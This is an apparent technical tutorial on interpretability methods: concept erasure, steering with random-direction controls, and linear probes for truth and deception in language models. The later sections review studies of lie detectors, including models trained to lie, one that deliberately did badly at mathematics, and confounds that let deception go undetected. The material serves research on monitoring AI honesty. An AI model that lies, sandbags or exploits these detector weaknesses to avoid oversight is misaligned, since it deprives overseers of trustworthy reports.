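To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can delete it from the activations and observe what happens to the output. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) does this with a series of probes:

1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe vector, $x\leftarrow x-(\hat w\cdot x)\,\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the vector scaled to length one.
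3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to BERT's final activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. For comparison, the study also removed an equal number of random directions. In the experiment below, BERT could see the words it was predicting, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

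| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
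| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The random control is necessary because, across all six features, accuracy fell more when INLP removed more directions. Removing grammatical links lowered accuracy the most, but only by 5 points more than the random control. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations for this feature, and removing any 738 destroys nearly all the information in them. The evidence is much stronger for the 12 parts of speech, whose removal lowered accuracy by 28 points more than the control.

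Probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by only about one point or less beyond the control. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a feature's probe accuracy and its importance, although six features are too few to rule one out.

A second control was to give the correct labels back to the model and retrain its word predictor. When the labels were types of grammatical link, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information too.

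### Why a perfect probe can remove the wrong thing

The cat example shows how this happens, even when the four kinds of text are equally common. The vector $(1,-1)$ reads "cat" perfectly. Removing the part of each activation along that vector leaves

$$\left(z_{\text{happy}}+\tfrac12 z_{\text{cat}}\right)(1,1).$$

Half of cat's effect remains, but it now lies along happy's direction. A new probe can detect cats with 75% accuracy, so INLP continues and removes $(1,1)$. That deletes the information about happiness and leaves every activation at zero.

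Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP can mix features in this way and eventually destroy the ones a task needs. They also tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the feature being removed. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the feature was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Removing it should have made no difference, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data for INLP. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words. A control that removes random directions would probably miss the error, because random directions seldom contain much of what the task needs.

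Stopping INLP early is not safe. In a test on artificial texts, a classifier that had not used the unwanted feature began to depend on it after some rounds, because the projections had mixed that feature with the useful ones.

### LEACE

*LEACE* replaces the series of probes with a single calculation. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the covariance between the activations and the labels. An edit of the form $r(x)=Px+b$ removes all linear information about the labels exactly when

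$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0.$$

For a yes-or-no feature, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a multiple of the difference of class means $\theta$. The condition therefore requires $P$ to send $\theta$ to zero, which gives both classes the same mean. Many choices of $P$ do this, and *LEACE* derives the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma_x$ has an inverse, the formula for a yes-or-no feature simplifies to

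$$r(x)=x-\theta\;\frac{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1}\theta}.$$

The fraction reads the feature with a probe vector that cancels other features, and the subtraction then takes place along $\theta$. INLP uses the same vector for both steps, which caused the trouble in the cat example. With LEACE, the fraction equals $z_{\text{cat}}-\tfrac12$ and the edited activation is

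$$\tfrac12(1,0)+z_{\text{happy}}(1,1).$$

Information about cats has disappeared and happiness is intact.

LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, while INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

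LEACE avoids several of the problems that Kumar and colleagues raised. It removes all linear information about the label from the data used to fit it, with one small edit instead of many. It also does not depend on which examples lie closest to a boundary. In the example with positive points at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the confound averages zero in both classes, so LEACE leaves the second entry unchanged.

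LEACE does not solve the problem of features that are correlated on average. If 90% of cat texts and 10% of other texts are happy, $\theta$ includes happiness. The second entry of an activation originally records only happiness, as 1 for happy texts and 0 for the rest. After LEACE, the 1 becomes 0.6 in cat texts and 1.4 in other texts, and the 0 becomes −0.4 in cat texts and 0.4 in other texts. The output of a model that uses happiness and ignores cats could therefore change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had been using "cat".

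Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to protect a feature $Y$ that the researcher names:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0\quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}.$$

Their method, SPLICE, keeps the covariance between the activations and $Y$ unchanged, so it protects only the features that the researcher includes in $Y$. They prove that preserving this covariance doesn't change the predictions of a classifier retrained on the edited activations without regularization, because any two projections that delete the same directions then lead to the same predictions. But it can matter in tests of whether the model uses the direction, where the model's later layers stay frozen.

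Removing one feature's direction can damage another feature if their directions overlap, even if the features are independent. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, removing one by orthogonal projection reduces the squared length of the other to $1-\rho^2$. For vectors 45 degrees apart, this halves the squared length. An oblique projection can preserve the other vector exactly, but it must enlarge some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is about 7 when $\rho=0.99$.

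### What a model can still read after erasure

LEACE removes only linear information, but the rest of the network is nonlinear. In the simplified Othello example, black and white pieces already had equal class means, so LEACE would not change the activations, even though a perceptron could recover the colour from them. If a model's output stays the same after erasure, the model may still be using the feature in a form that LEACE cannot remove.

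Even a linear score may remain informative by some measures. He et al. point out that the AUROC can stay above 0.5 when the class means are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for negative examples, and is 1 for 90% of positive examples and −9 for the other 10%. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.9.

A large effect is also hard to interpret, because the edit may damage more than the property it targets. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, one layer after another, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also satisfies $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, but changes the activations more, raised the loss to 3.24, so much of its damage was unrelated to parts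 of speech.

The same may be true of some of the damage from LEACE. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. Removing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than that predictor, so the edits probably gave later layers activations unlike any they had received in training.

### Steering and its controls

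Steering tests whether adding a direction to the model's activations changes the output in the expected way. Adding almost any large enough vector changes the output somehow, so the result needs to be compared with the effects of random directions. With only 20 random directions, as in the small test on reasoning types, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along the difference of means turned an additional 44, 30 and 18% of the wrong answers into "I don't know". Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text did so for 7, 9 and 1%. Confident mistakes barely changed in either case. With stronger steering, random directions also changed uncertain answers far more than confident ones.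 A steering effect limited to uncertain answers could therefore occur because those answers are easier to change.

*The Confidence Manifold* compared a direction for correct answers with random directions and directions orthogonal to it. The researchers found the direction using 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive push along this direction raised the measured outcome by 9.1 percentage points. Neither the random nor the orthogonal directions had a significant effect.

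Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because they mostly miss the few directions along which activations vary a lot. A stricter control would be the difference of means for an unrelated feature.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why it fails more often for some behaviours than others. He used 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. The steering vector was the average difference between Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations for the two answers.

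Two measurements predicted how reliably a behaviour could be steered. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction. If they all have length one and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is $c$, their cosine similarity to the steering vector, which is their average, has a mean of about $\sqrt c$ in a large dataset. This is 0.8 when $c=0.64$, so the vector describes most examples well, but only 0.2 when $c=0.04$, so it describes few of them well.

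The other predictor was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. A standard measure is

$$d'=\frac{m^+-m^-}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(s_+^2+s_-^2\right)}},$$

where $m^\pm$ and $s_\pm$ are the means and standard deviations of the two groups' positions along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple separation statistics are strong predictors across several model families and datasets. In its simulations of superposition, they tracked whether the steering vector pointed along the true feature direction. Both studies used the difference of means and both are correlational, so better separation may not be what makes steering work.

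Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probes were often poor steering vectors, which seems to conflict with these findings because the studies measured different things. How well the classes separate along the difference of means can predict how well that vector steers. But when a probe cancels other features, a high score shows only that some direction separates the classes.

Braun also compared vectors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they mostly succeeded or failed on the same behaviours, so finding one effective vector does not show that a behaviour has a unique direction.

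### Good probes that steer badly, and poor probes that steer well

A direction that changes one feature without affecting another can be almost useless for reading the feature it changes. Suppose "cat" adds 1 to the first entry of a two-entry activation, while "happy" varies continuously with a standard deviation of 10 and adds the same amount to both entries. Reading "cat" along $(1,0)$ gives an AUROC of only about 0.53, because the variation in "happy" is much larger than the effect of "cat". Adding $(1,0)$ to an activation still raises "cat" by one and leaves "happy" unchanged. The vector $(1,-1)$ reads "cat" perfectly, but adding it also lowers "happy".

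A good probe may also steer badly because it reads a confound that has no influence on the output, or because it reads the feature at a layer where the model has already finished using it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features, then ranked them by how closely they matched the probe vector and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

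Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity without changing any activations. They calculated the gradient of the model's next-token loss, which gives the effect of a very small push in each direction. If $\pi$ is the share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's $k$ directions, out of $d$ dimensions, their measure is

$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}.$$

Random directions would score about 0, and each extra unit means the share has doubled. Subtracting the score for a control task with random labels leaves the part specific to the feature. Across 12 features in Pythia-1B, the result was positive in 90% of measurements from training step 64 onward. The measure is useful for comparing layers or stages of training, but a small gradient does not rule out a large effect from a large change.

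The table gives the most reasonable interpretation of each combination of results when the experiments include suitable controls.

| Probe score | Steering | Removal | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works | Harms the output | The model probably uses the feature, or one correlated with it |
| High | Works | Little effect | The direction influences the output, but the model does not depend on it |
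| High | Fails | Harms the output | The model uses something the edit removed, and the steering vector may be wrong |
| High | Fails | Little effect | The feature is decodable, with no evidence of use at this layer |
| Low | Works | Any result | The direction influences the output, but other features may hide it from the probe |

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives an example of the second row. Adding a direction for language changed which language several models wrote in. Removing the direction sometimes had a strong effect but never completely erased the language, so the direction was probably only one part of a wider representation.

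Failed steering is weak evidence that a model does not use a probe's direction if the output cannot change further or the test cannot detect a change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe could recover the truth perfectly from a model's activations, yet small pushes along the probe's direction had no effect on two versions of the model. One version gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength, which limits its rate of truthful answers to at most about 0.3%. But it had given none before steering either, so the experiment could not have detected a push that made the model less truthful. Adding the same vector on every trial could also push some answers towards the truth and others away, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the correct answer determined the vector's sign.

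## Worked example: probes for truth and deception

Researchers have applied most of the tests described so far to probes for truth and deception, and they still disagree about what these probes detect. A truth probe should detect whether a statement is true. A deception probe should detect whether the model is trying to mislead its reader. The two properties often differ:

| | No attempt to deceive | Attempt to deceive |
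|---|---|---|
| True text | An ordinary correct answer | A misleading truth |
| False text | A mistake, a joke, a line in a play | A lie |

A perfect truth probe separates true statements from false ones, and a perfect deception probe separates honest statements from deceptive ones. If the training data contain only correct answers and lies, both probes get the same labels. The missing cases, honest mistakes and deceptive statements that are true, matter in practice. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

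Labels for truth usually come from tables of facts, such as which country a city is in. Labels for lies also require evidence that the model can give the correct answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The benchmark's training data counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Other parts of the benchmark define a lie as changing an answer under pressure, or as contradicting the model's established description of itself. A probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect the others.

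### Contrast-consistent search

Human labels are little help in finding out what a model knows about questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that answered "Yes" and one that answered "No". They collected the activation on each text's last token and subtracted the average of its group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would no longer separate the two groups. A linear probe then gave each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimised the average of

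$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second term penalises indecision, so if both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is $0+0.25$. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is $0.01+0.04$.

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would satisfy these rules. If so, a probe with a low loss might show what a model represents as true even when its output is false.

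Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. Since CCS can't determine which of its two groups is "true", the researchers used whichever assignment scored higher.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seem to have contained information about the correct answers that the model's outputs did not reflect. However, models behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on models that were lying.

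### Why a random word fits the loss equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special status under this loss. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, even the result of a coin flip for each one, and set

$$p^+=h,\qquad p^-=1-h.$$

The first term is $(h-h)^2=0$. The second is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The loss is therefore zero, its lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is $h$. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute $h$ from the activations, or that training would find such a probe.

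The researchers tested that with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On these prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods were no better than chance at identifying a review's sentiment. The other two methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word. CCS's results depended on its random starting weights, and many of the 50 runs identified the word perfectly.

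To do this, a linear probe needs a direction whose sign depends on the combination of the added word and the answer. A direction for "Banana" alone would raise or lower both probabilities together, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, and the first term penalises that. The combination is the same kind of product that kept linear probes from recovering the colour of Othello pieces, but here the product was linearly readable from the model's activations.

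In another experiment, the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion attributed to a character called Alice. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have detected only whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's sentence.

In a third experiment, the prompt gave no opinion about the question itself, but showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics. Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

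### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem examined why CCS works when it does. On five datasets where it did well, its average accuracy was 95.6%. Training with only the second term of the loss gave 93.8%. Training with only the first term, which pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one, gave 65.4%. That rule had motivated the method, but it contributed surprisingly little to its accuracy.

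The first term is easy to satisfy along a direction in which activations barely vary, because both probabilities are then close to 0.5. The second term pushes the probe towards directions with high variance. The researchers replaced both with one objective. If $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the centred activations for pair $i$, they look for the unit vector $\theta$ that minimises

$$2\sum_i(\theta\cdot x_i^+)(\theta\cdot x_i^-).$$

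The sum is strongly negative only if the two texts in most pairs lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The direction that minimizes the sum is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the activations, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. The method's accuracy was similar to that of CCS.

The other eigenvectors show whether the pairs contain more than one strong contrast, which would mean the dataset has not isolated a single feature. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. For COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stood out. The first eigenvector tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. A person still has to work out which feature each eigenvector tracks.

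### Truth and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that labels remove only part of this ambiguity. They trained small four-layer neural networks on activations from LLaMA-30B, following an earlier design by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 53 to 60%.

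CCS did no better on pairs of sentences with and without "not". Its loss was low, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, because it usually detected negation rather than truth. Centring should largely prevent a linear probe from using that difference, but the reported results came from a probe with a hidden layer.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued more generally that a probe might detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify" instead of truth alone. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be commonly believed or easy to verify too. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be consistent doesn't rule out these alternatives, since the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, always equals one.

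Marks and Tegmark responded by using simpler statements and more varied training data. Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

They also checked whether their probes merely detected likely text. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log probability that the model assigns to the text is 0.85. For the negated versions, it is −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflicted, so likelihood alone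 could not explain the truth probes' results.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures under negation with two directions. If $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones, they approximate an activation as

$$x=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic. The vector $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement, while the effect of $t_P$ reverses under negation. On affirmative statements alone, the difference of class means is $2(t_G+t_P)$. On negated statements, the true and false classes differ by $2(t_G-t_P)$. The first direction separates the negated classes by an amount proportional to

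$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer, can't tell true from false if the two are equally long, and gives reversed answers if $t_P$ is longer. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets one estimate $t_G$ separately. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies. Their method can't separate truth from a property that accompanies it in both kinds of statement, such as being commonly believed.

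### From false statements to strategic deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues moved from statements to the model's own behaviour in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Their main training set pairs honest and dishonest instructions with the same facts, each with its ending removed. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates this probe, describes it as a classifier on activations from one layer. Because both classes contain the same facts, the probe can't separate them by the facts' topic or vocabulary. But the label depends entirely on the instruction, so the probe could detect a request to be dishonest without detecting any deception.

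*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception with this kind of training. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, and the alarm threshold allowed 1% false alarms, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean detecting 56% of deceptive replies, and 0.999 would mean detecting 98%. Real scores may be distributed differently, so an operator has to measure the detection rate directly.

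The rate of false alarms also depends on which honest replies are in the test set. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on honest texts that looked deceptive. The probes often had high false-positive rates, including on harmless sarcasm and recited text.

A related ambiguity arises when a model obeys every instruction in the training data and the prescribed answer is always true, because "true" and "prescribed" then have identical labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes were perfect on new examples of this kind. When the truth and the prescribed answer conflicted, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for truth and the other had an AUROC of 0.080.

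### Eight detectors and a flat-earther

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* is the most direct test of such confounds. It compared eight existing methods on three models. The researchers asked 1,486 questions, once with an ordinary assistant prompt and once with a prompt that assigned a character, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly as the character.

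In this first version, the prompt alone reveals the label, so the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the character's prompt. They also built three more tests. The false answer was the likely one in the first test, matched a character's private belief in the second, and complied with a formatting instruction in the third. For example, the instruction might require square brackets, and the choices for 7 + 6 would be "(13)" and "[11]".

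The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for several of the probes. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same prompt | False is likely | False matches belief | False complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
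| Characters with a reason to be honest or to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second and third rows show probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The scores in the last column are far too low to be due to chance, which suggests that most of these probes responded strongly to compliance. The only earlier probe to score above 0.5 on that test ranked answers in the wrong order on other tests.

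The new probe is a logistic regression on simple facts. Its training data include questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. But other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests and still scored 0.171 with a shared prompt.

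These tests define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say. A model that plays a flat-earther on request meets this definition but isn't clearly deceiving anyone. The new probe's success is therefore evidence that it detects false text, whether or not the model intends to mislead.

### New kinds of lies

Other results from 2026 on generalisation vary widely. The most encouraging come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes only on falsehoods about the context in a prompt and tested them on falsehoods about the model itself. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. On eight models trained to have a hidden problem, one of the main probes had a median AUROC of 0.908. The exception was a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, on which the probes reached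 only 0.63.

*Did you lie?* reports worse results. The researchers trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt asked for the lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities performed much worse when the models had been trained to lie. The two studies used different models and probes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

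A pooled score can hide this kind of failure. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies the models told without being instructed to. The researchers point out that these lies were subtle.

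Training prompts seem to matter more than most other choices. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variance in performance to the design of the system prompt. Using a single probe for all types of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032. Using the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108, but that figure is inflated because the probes were chosen by their test results.

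*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only a few, which could reconcile the findings. How well a probe transfers would then depend on which of these directions it learns from its training data. The paper recommends training on very diverse data, but warns that new types of deception could still escape detection.

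### Which checks the studies ran

The table lists the checks in five of the studies. A dash means that the check is not among a study's main experiments.

| Study | Confounds | Capacity | Layer | Simple baseline | Shift | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Misleading prompts | Very few training pairs | Middle and last | Model's own answers | New tasks | – |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Inserted words and opinions | Random probe weights | Several | Clustering | Altered prompts | – |
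| Levinstein and Herrmann | Negation | – | Three late layers | – | New topics, negation | – |
| Marks and Tegmark | Likelihood, negation | Difference of means | Every layer, by swapping activations | Prompting with examples | New topics and sentence forms | Yes |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | Three reversed confounds | – | Validation data | – | Role-play | – |

Excess capacity is unlikely to explain the accuracy of the best truth probes, because a probe that has only memorised number words can't classify statements about Spanish vocabulary.

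The choice of layer matters more. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order. The problem disappeared only in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues' formula predicts this if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ in early layers. Choosing the earliest layer that is accurate on affirmative statements would therefore have selected one of the worst layers for negated statements.

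The most useful simple baseline for a deception probe is to ask the model whether it lied and measure the probability of each answer. In *Telling FIBS*, this baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight trained models, about the same as the probe's 0.908. The probes may still take less compute or be harder to fool, but their score doesn't show that the activations contain more information about lying than the model's answers.

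### Does the model use the truth direction?

Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 whether statements about Spanish words were true. They added a probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements, or subtracted it from those on true ones. An effect of 0 means the model's judgement did not change, and 1 means it confidently treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. The table gives the effects on the 13-billion-parameter model.

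| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference of means worked much better than logistic regression in the intervention, although both classified the statements about equally well. A direction for likely text also had a large effect (last row), which weakens the case that the model used truth specifically. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in these statements and −0.89 in the negated versions, so repeating the intervention on the negated versions would help to separate the two explanations.

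Later results are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that directions classifying truth across all domains failed to steer the model. Palit and colleagues removed features that contributed to their truth probe's score but not to the model's next word. The average score fell from 41.9 to 29.8, and the next word changed in 25% of prompts. In the same test for toxicity, the next word never changed. The processing behind the probe's score therefore seems to overlap more with the processing that produces the output for truth than for toxicity, but the test does not show that the model relies on the truth probe's direction.

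### What these probes can support

For simple factual statements, a truth probe on the larger Llama 2 models transfers across topics and, with suitable training data, to negated statements. Shifting activations along the probe's direction can also change the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. These results go beyond decoding and make it plausible that the models linearly represent something close to truth, although the feature could still be "commonly believed" or "easy to verify".

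A probe can be useful for detecting deception even if it doesn't isolate deception. Suppose an operator wants to catch models that follow instructions to lie, and tests the probe on realistic traffic of that kind. If the probe catches enough lies with few enough false alarms, it may not matter that it partly responds to the instruction. But the operator can't assume that the same probe would detect a lie that the model tells without being instructed to.

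To show that a probe isolates deception, researchers would need examples from all four cells of the table at the start of this section. The probe should flag misleading truths as well as lies, but not mistakes or recited falsehoods. Instructions, personas and likelihood would also have to vary independently of the label, or the probe could pass by detecting one of them.
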